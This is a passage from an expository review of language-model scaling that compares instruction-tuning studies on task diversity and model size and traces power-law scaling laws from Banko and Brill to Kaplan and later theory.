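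A direct way to measure the effect of similarity is to remove the closest training tasks and train again. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) includes this control in a study of 1 to 16 training tasks. When the held-out task was to find the number before a given one, the study trained extra models without the task of finding the number after it. It also doubled the training time for one 16-task model, so that each task got as much training as in an 8-task model. Removing the closest tasks from ZeroPrompt would separate the benefit of having 800 tasks from the benefit of having a near-copy of each test question among them.

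### Three sizes and no worked examples

The difference in the number of model sizes tested explains much less. Xu and colleagues compared three sizes and Wang and colleagues five, so ZeroPrompt gives less information about the shape of the curve. But the gap between the smallest and largest model doesn't depend on how many sizes lie between them. Over ZeroPrompt's 30-fold range of sizes, the Tk-Instruct slope would give the largest model a lead of 15 to 18 points. The two smallest Tk-Instruct models, which have no counterpart in ZeroPrompt, don't explain the steep trend either, because they barely differed from each other.

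Noise is also an unlikely explanation. Each ZeroPrompt result in the list of 27 tasks is an average of five runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the spread between runs was about half a point on a typical production task, and it should be smaller for an average over many tasks. A lead of 2.1 points is probably real, and a lead of 15 points would have been easy to detect.

The lack of worked examples could matter more. ZeroPrompt's models never received any, and Tk-Instruct's gain from size almost vanished without them, so the two studies disagree less when their inputs are alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ZeroPrompt's 12-billion-parameter model led by 14.3 points after training on 100 tasks, also without examples.

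The ceiling and the similarity between training and unseen tasks together explain most of the disagreement. The two are linked, because a small model trained on very similar tasks can get near the ceiling on unseen ones.

### Later tests of variety against size

Testing whether a greater variety of training tasks can substitute for a larger model requires several model sizes, several task counts for each size, and unseen tasks on which the models can still improve. Most later studies vary only the training tasks.

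Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts. *InternBootcamp* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8, 32, 128 or 512 reasoning tasks and found near-linear gains on a benchmark of 118 tasks. With 8 tasks, training broke down after 300 steps because the model's answers to each problem had become either all right or all wrong, which left nothing to learn from. The experiment shows that variety helps, but it used only one model size, and the training tasks could come from the same categories as the test tasks.

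Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, dealt with the overlap by holding out 50 of their 400 environments, each a program that generates one kind of problem and checks the answers. They trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, and every model's accuracy on the held-out environments rose with each larger collection. Since a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the gain came from variety rather than the amount of data. Three of the models had 1.5 billion parameters and one had 7 billion, but the largest was a base model and the others had already gone through further training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

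*Cyber-Zero* (2025) comes closer to the right design because, like Google's Flan studies, it varies both model size and task count. It tunes models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of a collection of cybersecurity challenges. Performance mostly rose with the share of challenges. On one benchmark, the 14-billion model scored 60.4 percent without tuning, 58.2 percent with a tenth of the challenges, and 73.6 percent with all of them. The gains were smaller on a benchmark of professional-level challenges. Models far larger than ZeroPrompt's smallest therefore still benefit from more tasks. This supports the idea that more tasks can substitute for size only if the small models gain more than the large ones, and steady gains at every size are equally compatible with a constant gap.

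Two studies with small models help explain when size could stop mattering. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained a model with roughly 5 million parameters to apply text-replacement rules, such as changing "iss" to "art" in "mississippi" to get "martissippi". They kept the total at one million examples and varied the number of distinct rules. The model failed on unseen rules when trained on fewer than 300 rules but succeeded when trained on more than 1,000, even though it saw fewer examples of each.

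A tiny model was therefore large enough for this skill once the rules were varied enough, which fits Xu and colleagues' explanation for sales-call tasks. But models trained only on tightly patterned rules, such as ones made of repeated characters, failed on less patterned rules, and 500 or fewer training rules were never enough.

Greater model size also cannot always make up for a lack of diversity in the training data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) varied the diversity of the pretraining text for models with 1, 4 and 10 layers. Deeper models learned faster at every level of diversity, but when the text was least varied, all three failed to recall facts in unfamiliar contexts.

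## FLAN and the Flan Collection: when small models lose and large ones keep gaining

The Tk-Instruct and ZeroPrompt studies disagree about how much extra parameters help after instruction tuning, but neither reported a size at which tuning did harm. In 2021, Wei and colleagues had found that their tuned models, called FLAN, beat the untuned versions on unseen tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but did worse at 8 billion and below. The largest Tk-Instruct model had 11 billion parameters, so all the evidence for the log-linear trend in that study comes from sizes at or near those where tuning harmed FLAN.

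### Five sizes, forty tasks

Wei and colleagues tuned versions of LaMDA-PT with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks from seven clusters. LaMDA-PT is a Google model with the same single-component (decoder-only) design as GPT-3, whereas T5 has a two-part (encoder-decoder) design.

The models were tested on 15 data sets from three other clusters, which covered judging whether one sentence implies another, answering factual questions without a source text, and reasoning about everyday situations. On tasks from the tuning data, larger tuned models scored higher. On the held-out tasks, tuning substantially improved the two largest models and lowered the scores of the other three.

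Wei and colleagues conclude that the benefits of instruction tuning "emerge only with sufficient model scale". That wording suggests a threshold, but the result doesn't require one. It concerns the gap between tuned and untuned models, whereas the log-linear claim concerns the tuned score alone. If both scores follow straight lines in log10(N), the gap is

gap = (a_t - a_u) + (b_t - b_u) log10(N)

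where a_t and b_t are the constant and slope for tuned models, and a_u and b_u those for untuned ones. If the tuned line is steeper, it crosses the untuned line at some size. Suppose tuned models gain 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters, untuned ones gain 6, and the lines meet at 20 billion. Tuning then costs 6 points at 2 billion parameters and adds 6 at 200 billion, with no sudden change anywhere. FLAN's result is therefore compatible with a log-linear trend. It places the crossing somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion, an 8.5-fold range.

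The experiment also used only one set of held-out clusters. Wei and colleagues write that they would ideally have rotated the clusters, which would probably have smoothed out an oddity in the baseline, where the untuned model's scores on reading comprehension and sentiment analysis fell as it grew.

### The capacity hypothesis

Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a possible explanation for the losses. Learning the roughly 40 training tasks may fill a small model's entire capacity, so that it does worse on unseen tasks. A large model would need only part of its capacity for those tasks and would also learn to follow instructions, so it could use the remaining capacity on unseen tasks.

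The FLAN paper does not define or measure capacity. Taken literally, though, its capacity explanation predicts that tuning on 40 or more tasks should make models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, and that adding tasks should make them worse still.

Two other studies contradict the first prediction. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tuned T5 to produce T0. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tuned BLOOM, a family of decoder-only models, on tasks in 46 languages.

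| Study | Base models | Tuning data | Effect of tuning on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Decoder-only, 422 million to 137 billion | About 40 tasks | Lower scores up to 8 billion, higher from 68 billion |
| Sanh and colleagues | Encoder-decoder, 3 billion and 11 billion | 39 data sets | Higher scores at both sizes |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Decoder-only, 560 million to 176 billion | 71 tasks | Higher scores even at 560 million, with a gap that widens with size |

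The smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, is a fourteenth the size of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT model, but it still gained from tuning. In both families, larger models gained more. The results differ only in the size at which tuning stops hurting and starts helping. For BLOOM, that size would have to be below 560 million parameters, if it exists at all.

### Forty combinations of size and task count

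Testing the second prediction requires adding tasks at several model sizes. *The Flan Collection*, a Google paper, did this with five sizes of T5, tuning them on 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and all of its tasks. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists the tuned versions at 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection* gives the full number of tasks as both 1,836 and 1,873, a difference too small to matter on a logarithmic scale.

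Every run included eight held-in tasks, four on question answering and four on whether one text implies another, and the rest were chosen at random. The held-out test was MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects from the sciences to business.

Held-out scores rose log-linearly with the number of tasks. Only T5-small, with 80 million parameters, peaked before the full set of tasks. T5-base was still improving, although it has about a thirtieth of the parameters of the LaMDA-PT model whose capacity 40 tasks supposedly filled. The second prediction of the literal version of the capacity hypothesis therefore also fails, except perhaps at the smallest size.

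A weaker version fits the held-in scores better. These scores peaked near 200 tasks and then fell slightly, with larger models peaking later and falling less. This would be expected if tasks compete for parameters and larger models have more to divide among them. But the explanation may be simpler. If training length stayed fixed, each held-in task received a smaller share of training as the number of tasks grew, and larger models may need fewer examples to retain a task.

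The log-linear trend in this experiment relates performance to the number of tasks, not the number of parameters. *The Flan Collection* plots a curve for each model size but fits no formula across sizes. It therefore supports the Tk-Instruct finding that more tasks help, but it doesn't test the finding about model size.

The task count is also a rough measure. The paper estimates that 1,556 of the tasks, about 85 percent, came from the Tk-Instruct benchmark. The researchers removed one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture and retuned the 3-billion-parameter model. Its MMLU score fell only from 47.3 to 46.8 without the Tk-Instruct tasks, but to 44.7 without a far smaller group of tasks from T0's training data. Most of the tasks counted on the trend's horizontal axis therefore contributed little to the result, and the paper warns against expecting gains beyond 1,800 tasks without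 attention to their diversity and quality.

### How tasks compete inside a model

Later work has made the idea of competition more precise. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied it in pretraining, first with small artificial networks that learn 32 tasks at once. Each task is within reach of the networks, so a failure to learn it reflects the mixture of tasks. All the tasks share a layer, and the number of units in that layer is its width. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility:

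utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose a common task supplies 95 percent of the examples and a rare one 5 percent, and that the features in each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying importance by the task's share of examples gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04 for the common task's first five features, and 0.05 for the rare task's best feature. A network of width 4 learns the four features with the highest utility, which all belong to the common task. A network needs a width of at least 5 to learn anything about the rare task, however much data it is trained on.

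Width also determines whether a network retains what it has learned. A batch with rare examples moves the parameters towards the rare task. A narrow network still has features to learn for the common tasks, so the next updates are strong and undo the change before another rare example arrives. A wide network has nearly finished learning the common tasks, so their updates are weak and progress on the rare task accumulates.

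To check this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then supplied the missing examples in one burst, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each burst and then forgot it, while wide ones retained it and improved further.

They repeated the test with real language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), into the training text at rates from about a thousand examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text also tended to align by chance with updates for the comparison task, with an average similarity of 0.10, where 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter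 model, the similarity was practically zero.

Huang and colleagues did not study instruction tuning, and they describe their account as complementary to others, such as limits on what a small model can represent. But their account suggests a better version of the capacity hypothesis, in which the tuning tasks displace other skills rather than fill the model up. During tuning, the model no longer trains on ordinary text, so nothing restores the skills that the 40 tuning tasks don't use, and in a small model the new updates may overwrite them.

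Interference would explain a loss at 422 million parameters more easily than one at 8 billion, because it had almost vanished at 1 billion in the one task where Huang and colleagues measured it.

### Why tuning harmed LaMDA-PT and helped T5

If capacity doesn't explain the opposite results, some other difference between the experiments must. The number of tasks doesn't seem to be that difference, because T0 gained at 3 billion parameters after tuning on 39 data sets, about as many as FLAN had. FLAN's tasks also transfer to small models. According to *The Flan Collection*, a 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on FLAN's 2021 collection scored 41.4 on MMLU, well above the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The paper doesn't list an untuned score, so the size of the gain is unknown.

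Better tuning recipes do raise the scores of small models. The 2022 version of the collection mixes prompts with and without worked examples and adds inverted tasks, such as giving the model an answer and asking for the question. With the full recipe, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 50.3 on MMLU without worked examples in the input. Removing worked examples from the tuning data lowered this to 47.3, and removing the inverted tasks lowered it to 41.7.

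But T0 improved without worked examples, and FLAN's 2021 data already included some inverted tasks. These techniques explain why later small models did so well, but not why tuning made FLAN's small models worse.

Sanh and colleagues noticed the conflict with FLAN at the time and proposed two explanations. The first was that their prompts, written by 36 contributors, were deliberately varied in style. Training on more prompts per data set improved T0's median score on most held-out data sets, whereas Wei and colleagues found that going from one to ten templates made almost no difference. The second was that the base models were pretrained differently, T5 to fill in short hidden spans of text and LaMDA-PT to predict the next token.

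The base model matters. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares several designs pretrained on the same 168 billion tokens, before and after tuning on T0's tasks. Decoder-only models trained to predict the next token did best before tuning, but encoder-decoder models trained to fill in hidden spans did best afterward.

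That comparison does not fully control for size, because the encoder-decoder models had 11 billion parameters and the others 4.8 billion, a choice that equalized the amount of computation. Wang, Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by giving a 4.8-billion-parameter decoder-only model 51 billion more tokens of pretraining, either with the same next-token objective or with hidden spans. After tuning, the model that switched to hidden spans did better on unseen tasks by a significant margin. Models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of pretraining text can therefore gain quite different amounts from the same tuning.

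With 11 billion parameters, T0 matched or beat the 137-billion-parameter FLAN on four of the six datasets where Sanh and colleagues compare them. The base model cannot be the whole explanation, though, because BLOOM is decoder-only like FLAN and still gained from instruction tuning at 560 million parameters.

A difference in the baselines may explain more. Wei and colleagues did not give the untuned LaMDA-PT the instructions they gave FLAN, because its scores on most free-text tasks would have been near zero. When told to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued the sentence in English. They instead tested it with OpenAI's prompts for GPT-3, which look like ordinary text to be continued and which OpenAI had tuned by hand to get the best scores from GPT-3.

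Wang, Roberts and colleagues measured how much this helps an untuned model.

| Untuned model | Score with GPT-3's prompts | Score with T0's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, 4.8 billion | 44.2 | 42.4 |
| Encoder-decoder, 11 billion | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Random guessing | 32.9 | 41.7 |

The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so each score is comparable only to the guessing score below it. With T0's prompts, both untuned models were at or near chance, so tuning could hardly lower their scores. With GPT-3's prompts, the untuned decoder-only model was 11 points above chance, so its score had more room to fall.

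The BLOOM study used T0-style prompts, and even the untuned 176-billion-parameter model scored close to chance. The same change in a small model's abilities could therefore appear as a gain in one study and a loss in the other. This is my interpretation and hasn't been tested, since no single study compared both kinds of prompt across model sizes.

FLAN's losses may still be real in practice, since someone with an 8-billion-parameter model and a well-written prompt could have been better off leaving it untuned. Prompt wording can matter that much. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test that FLAN also held out, T0's median score rose from 33.65 to 57.93 percent when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions and left only the text to complete. Even at its full size of 137 billion parameters, FLAN gained little on such tasks, beating the untuned model on only three of seven commonsense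 and pronoun-resolution tasks.

On some tests the pattern reverses, with tuning helping small models and harming large ones. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how often BLOOM models completed a short computer program correctly on the first attempt. Tuning raised the rate from 0.8 to 2.2 percent at 560 million parameters but lowered it from 15.5 to 12.1 percent at 176 billion. They attribute the drop to tuning on mostly short answers, which led the largest model to write programs with 70 percent fewer characters.

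FLAN also used less tuning data, with 246 million tokens, about a fiftieth of the 13 billion that Wang, Roberts and colleagues used when they followed T0's recipe. If tuning hurt a model simply by using up its capacity, the longer training should have hurt it more.

### More rules or more examples

Adding a task to a natural-language collection usually also adds examples, a new source and a new style of prompt. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, separate these effects with the text-replacement rules they also used in *Only-IF*. Each rule acts as a task, and they again keep the total at a million examples.

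As in that study, many rules with few examples of each worked better than few rules with many, and performance on unseen rules switched abruptly from failure to success at around 400 rules. Similarly, Tk-Instruct gained little from more than about 64 instances per task. By contrast, FLAN was tuned on only about 40 tasks, but with as many as 30,000 examples from each data set.

Zhang and colleagues then added cases in which the rule does not apply and the correct answer is the unchanged input. Models trained on few rules always returned the input, so they were right only when the rule didn't apply. A test that mixes both kinds of case would give such a model partial credit even though it never applies the rule, much as copying an example earns points on the Tk-Instruct benchmark.

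Variety in the examples can partly make up for a shortage of rules. In another test, the string to be replaced appeared between 1 and 20 times in each input. Models trained on 500 rules scored zero if the string had appeared exactly once in every training example, but 62 percent if it had appeared 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 200 rules they scored zero either way.

Training on an uneven mixture of rules has the same effect as training on fewer rules. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse, while those trained on 10,000 or 100,000 barely declined. This agrees with *The Flan Collection*, where not balancing the data sources lowered the 3-billion-parameter T5's MMLU score from 50.3 to 45.4.

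The main experiments used one small network trained from scratch, so they cannot show whether a larger model would need fewer rules. Zhang and colleagues also tested Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a harder task, in which the model had to replace a word and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters. After training on few different instructions, the model solved only the cases that required no change, despite its pretraining. At 9,000 instructions, halving the training set hurt performance only when the cut was uneven.

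## How power laws for language models were established: from Banko and Brill to Kaplan

The instruction-tuning studies compared models whose sizes differed by at most about 325-fold, which is often too narrow a range to tell one gently bending curve from another. The scaling laws came from earlier research that measured performance over far wider ranges, varying first the amount of training data and later model size.

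### Accuracy against the logarithm of data

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001), two Microsoft researchers, tried to improve a grammar checker by collecting more text instead of improving the algorithm. The task was to choose between easily confused words, such as "principle" and "principal", and it needed no manual labeling because well-edited text already contains the right word. They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and they described the learning curves as "log-linear".

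Banko and Brill's figures for "then" and "than" show how little two measurements reveal about a curve's shape. Accuracy rose from 96.24 percent with a million words to 98.78 percent with a billion. A log-linear formula fits this as a gain of about 0.85 points per tenfold increase in data. A power law with an exponent of 0.16 fits it equally well as a fall in error from 3.76 to 1.22 percent. At 10 billion words, the log-linear formula predicts 99.6 percent accuracy and the power law 99.2. At 100 billion, the log-linear formula gives an impossible 100.5 percent, and the power law gives 99.4.

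Banko and Brill also used "log-linear" to describe how the amount of information each method had to store grew with the training text. But both axes of their storage graph are logarithmic, so a straight line on it is a power law. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) later estimated the exponent at about 0.72, which means that ten times as much text required about five times as much storage.

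In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pretrained image-recognition networks at Google on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures. Software had labelled the pictures, and about 20 percent of the labels were wrong. They then tuned each network to find objects in photographs. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining pictures, from 31.9 out of 100 with 30 million pictures to 36.8 with 300 million.

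Part of that rise may come from longer training. Each network made four passes over its pictures, so the one with ten times as many pictures also trained for ten times as many steps. A network that made 150 passes over the 1.2 million pictures of ImageNet, a standard data set with cleaner labels, scored 34.5, better than the network trained on 30 million pictures for a roughly similar number of steps.

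Sun and colleagues found that a larger network gained more from the extra pictures. Switching from ImageNet to the 300 million pictures added 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. They suspected that an earlier study, which used up to 100 million pictures, had seen performance level off mainly because its networks were smaller. If so, a researcher who adds data while keeping the model fixed may measure the limits of the model rather than the effect of more data.

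### The best model for each amount of data

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu designed their experiments around this problem. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size and training settings that gave the lowest error on separate validation data, then plotted that error against the amount of training data. The project used about 50 years of GPU time.

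Their speech-recognition results show why the search was necessary. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters at around 860 hours. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this state "capacity-limited": further data mostly repeats patterns that the model cannot fully represent. The best-model curve avoids these plateaus by switching to larger models as the data grow.

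In all four domains, the error of the best model followed a power law in the amount of data:

error = a / D^β

Here D is the amount of training data, a is a constant for the problem, and β is the exponent.

| Domain | What counts as error | Exponent β | Fall in error with ten times the data | Growth in best model size with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% | Not estimated |
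| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 14 to 15% | 4.9 to 6.0 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 to 0.095 | 19 to 20% | 6.0 to 8.3 times |
| Classifying images | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 51% | 3.7 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 | 49 to 50% | Not estimated |

Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The error in estimating a coin's chance of landing heads, for example, has an exponent of 0.5, because four times as many tosses halve the typical error. Language models improved much more slowly. At an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss would take about 36,000 times as much text.

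Changing the network's design or the training algorithm moved the whole curve up or down but left the exponent almost unchanged. For character prediction, two training algorithms gave exponents of 0.0936 and 0.0954, although one had about 5 percent lower loss throughout. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the data.

The exponent also depends on the measure. The same image classifiers had an exponent of 0.309 when only the first guess counted, 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right, and 0.350 for the loss. A study of unseen tasks could therefore find a different trend in the same models if it scored them differently.

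### Guessing, power law and floor

Hestness and colleagues divided the typical learning curve into three regions. In the first, models have very little data and do no better than guessing. Image classifiers with fewer than about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 classes had a loss of around 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is the loss from giving every class equal probability. The power law holds in the middle region. In the last region, the curve flattens towards an irreducible error caused by mislabelled examples and real unpredictability in the data. No real application in the study reached this last region, and the researchers confirmed it only on toy problems.

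A trend measured across the boundary between two regions will look curved even if the middle region is perfectly regular. This may have happened with the Tk-Instruct scores, since the two smallest models were probably close to guessing on classification tasks.

The straightness of the middle region also depends on how thoroughly the researchers tune their models. On the largest subsets, models drifted above the expected line, so Hestness and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate further, which closed much of the gap. The extra tuning was sensible, because a poorly trained model is a poor measure of the value of data. But they tuned most where the results departed from the law, so the law looks somewhat better than it would have with equal tuning everywhere.

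Their results also suggest that data must grow faster than the model. For the main word-prediction models, the best size grew as D^0.69, so a model ten times larger is the best choice only with about 28 times as much text. For image models, it takes about 56 times as much data.

These experiments changed the data and let the model size follow. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied both independently on six image data sets and three text data sets. On ImageNet and the largest text collection, for instance, they shrank the model in fourfold steps to as little as 1/4,096 of its full size. Whenever they held the data fixed, a larger model reduced the error at first, and then the gains levelled off at a value that the amount of data determined. They summarized the middle of the curve as

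error = c + a/D^α + b/N^β

where c is the irreducible error. If D stays fixed, increasing N removes the last term and nothing else. With a slightly extended version of this formula, they used models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data to predict results at full scale, with typical errors under 5 percent.

### Kaplan's experiments

In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University applied the approach to Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, T5 and nearly all later language models. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, a roughly 2-million-fold range. These counts leave out the tables that convert tokens into numbers, because including them blurred the trend.

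The training text, WebText2, was a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least a few upvotes. It contained about 23 billion tokens, and the researchers set aside 660 million of them for testing. Most runs used passages of 1,024 tokens and lasted 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, totaling 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes over the text.

They varied one quantity at a time:

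- For model size, they trained each model to near convergence on the full text.
- For data, they trained a single model of about 710 million parameters on subsets as small as 22 million tokens, and stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell.
- For computation, they took the best loss that any model size reached with a given budget, and adjusted for the inefficiency of training in fixed-size batches.

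The shape of the network had little effect. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The formulas can therefore describe a model by its parameter count, N, alone.

### From a straight line to an exponent

The law that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size is

L = (Nc / N)^αN

where L is the loss, αN is the exponent and Nc is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides turns it into the equation of a straight line:

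log10(L) = αN log10(Nc) - αN log10(N)

Kaplan et al. modelled the loss L of a language model with N parameters as L = (Nc/N)^αN, and fitted αN = 0.076 and Nc = 8.8 × 10^13. A graph of log10(L) against log10(N) is therefore a straight line with slope -αN. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 at 100 million parameters and 2.38 at 1 billion, so log10(L) falls by 0.076, from 0.452 to 0.376.

The other constant, Nc, comes from the height of the line. The formula gives a loss of 1 at Nc parameters, or 88 trillion, which is almost 59,000 times the size of Kaplan and colleagues' largest model. They warn that Nc has no fundamental meaning, because it changes with how the text is divided into tokens.

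Noise affects the measured exponent less when the models span a wide range of sizes. The loss of a small model varied by about 0.05 from run to run. If two models had 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, and the larger one's loss came out 0.05 too high, the measured exponent would be 0.044 instead of 0.076. If the smaller model had 1 million parameters instead, the same error would give an exponent of 0.073.

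Under the formula, making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^-0.076 = 0.84, a fall of 16 percent at any starting size. From 1 to 10 billion parameters, the loss falls from 2.38 to 1.99, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 9 to 14 percent. From 10 to 100 billion, the loss falls to 1.67. The second fall is smaller than the first (0.32 compared with 0.38), whereas a log-linear trend would keep them equal.

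Kaplan and colleagues also tried a logarithm, and it fitted visibly worse. They could tell because their models covered a wide range of parameter counts. A logarithmic curve that matches their power law at 1 and 10 million parameters predicts a loss of 2.08 at 1 billion, where the power law predicts 2.38. That difference of 0.3 is about six times the variation between runs. The five Tk-Instruct models cover only a 183-fold range, which makes such a comparison much harder.

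### Three separate laws and one joint law

The laws for data and computation have the same form as the one for size.

| Quantity | Exponent | Constant | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 8.8 × 10^13 parameters | 16% | About 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 5.4 × 10^13 tokens | 20% | About 1,500 times |
| Computation | 0.050 | 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days | 11% | About 1 million times |

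A petaflop-day is the computation a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second. Each law holds only when the other two quantities are not in short supply. The law for parameters, for instance, requires plenty of text and training time.

Real models face limits on both size and text, so Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

L = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

The formula reduces to the law for model size if the text is unlimited, since the second term vanishes, and to the law for data if the model is unlimited, since the first term vanishes. Kaplan et al. refitted all four constants to results in which model size and data varied together, and obtained αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. The losses below are calculated from the formula with these values, and those for 10 and 100 billion parameters extrapolate beyond the largest model in the experiment.

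| Parameters | 1 billion tokens of text | 22 billion tokens | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| 10 billion | 2.75 | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| 100 billion | 2.75 | 2.02 | 1.63 |

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.37 with unlimited text but by only 0.04 with a billion tokens, where the model is data-limited. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, where one pass over the text took 40 steps.

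From the same fit, Kaplan and colleagues calculated how much text a model needs to come within about 2 percent of its loss with unlimited text:

D ≈ 5,000 × N^0.74

This gives about 23 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 126 billion for 10 billion, so a tenfold larger model needs only 5.5 times as much text. Hestness and colleagues' results for word prediction imply 28 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out the disagreement but did not resolve it. The two groups asked somewhat different questions, since Hestness and colleagues looked for the best model for a given amount of text, while Kaplan and colleagues looked for enough text to keep a given model from overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional computation should be used for larger models, but in 2022 the Chinchilla experiment revised the balance in favour of more text.

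They also found that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. If training uses computation as efficiently as possible, the amount of text grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually drops below what the law for data allows. The two predictions conflict at around a trillion parameters and a loss of about 1.7, although the researchers say this point could shift tenfold in either direction. They suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of language.

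### Where the exponent comes from

The law for model size has no floor, and this probably explains much of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and the value of about 0.35 that recent fits give. For a power law with a floor, the slope on logarithmic axes at any point is

slope = -α × (reducible loss / total loss)

If α is 0.35, the apparent exponent is 0.076 where the reducible part of the loss is 22 percent of the total. The constants that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained by refitting the Chinchilla data give an apparent exponent of 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion, on either side of Kaplan's value. The floor may not fully explain Kaplan's result, though, because the same constants give 0.24 at 1 million parameters. The line should therefore bend noticeably over Kaplan's range, but Kaplan and colleagues reported a steady trend. Either the refitted formula fails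 for very small models, or the difference in text and training matters.

Researchers disagree about whether the exponent is a property of the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that it is not. They propose that the reducible loss includes one term inversely proportional to the network's width and another inversely proportional to its depth. The number of parameters is roughly 12 × width² × depth, so doubling both width and depth makes the model eight times larger and halves both terms, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size. They also derive exponents of 1/3 for data and 1/6 for computation, and argue that different data and designs change only the constants. With these exponents fixed, their formula agrees well with the measured losses of three model families, including Chinchilla's, once they exclude undertrained models. They describe the evidence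 on width and depth as weaker for Pythia, one of the three families, because its models cover a limited range of sizes.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the scaling exponent for data from two measurements of the text: how quickly additional context makes the next token more predictable, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them. If the text determines these rates, it also determines the exponent. The learning curves of trained models were consistent with the prediction.

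Barkeshli and colleagues tested the question by training small two-layer Transformers on simpler, artificial text. When each token depended only on the one before, the exponent for model size was about 0.98. It was 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer Transformer and about 0.5 on real web text, or 0.35 with the more usual way of setting initial parameters and learning rates. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5 throughout.

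These results are evidence against a single universal exponent, but they don't rule one out. Liu and Gore's argument assumes that the next token is fairly predictable, and the simplest artificial text was much less predictable than real text, so it may fall outside their theory. The change from 0.35 to 0.5 on the same web text is harder for them to explain, but it comes from two-layer networks, and their formula describes large models. Barkeshli and colleagues also found power laws when the training data were random walks on a random network of points, which contain no power laws. Power-law scaling can therefore arise without power laws in the data, even if the data affect the exponent.

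For prediction, the uncertainty matters more than the theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating any such law as describing only the range in which it was measured.

### Loss on text and scores on tasks

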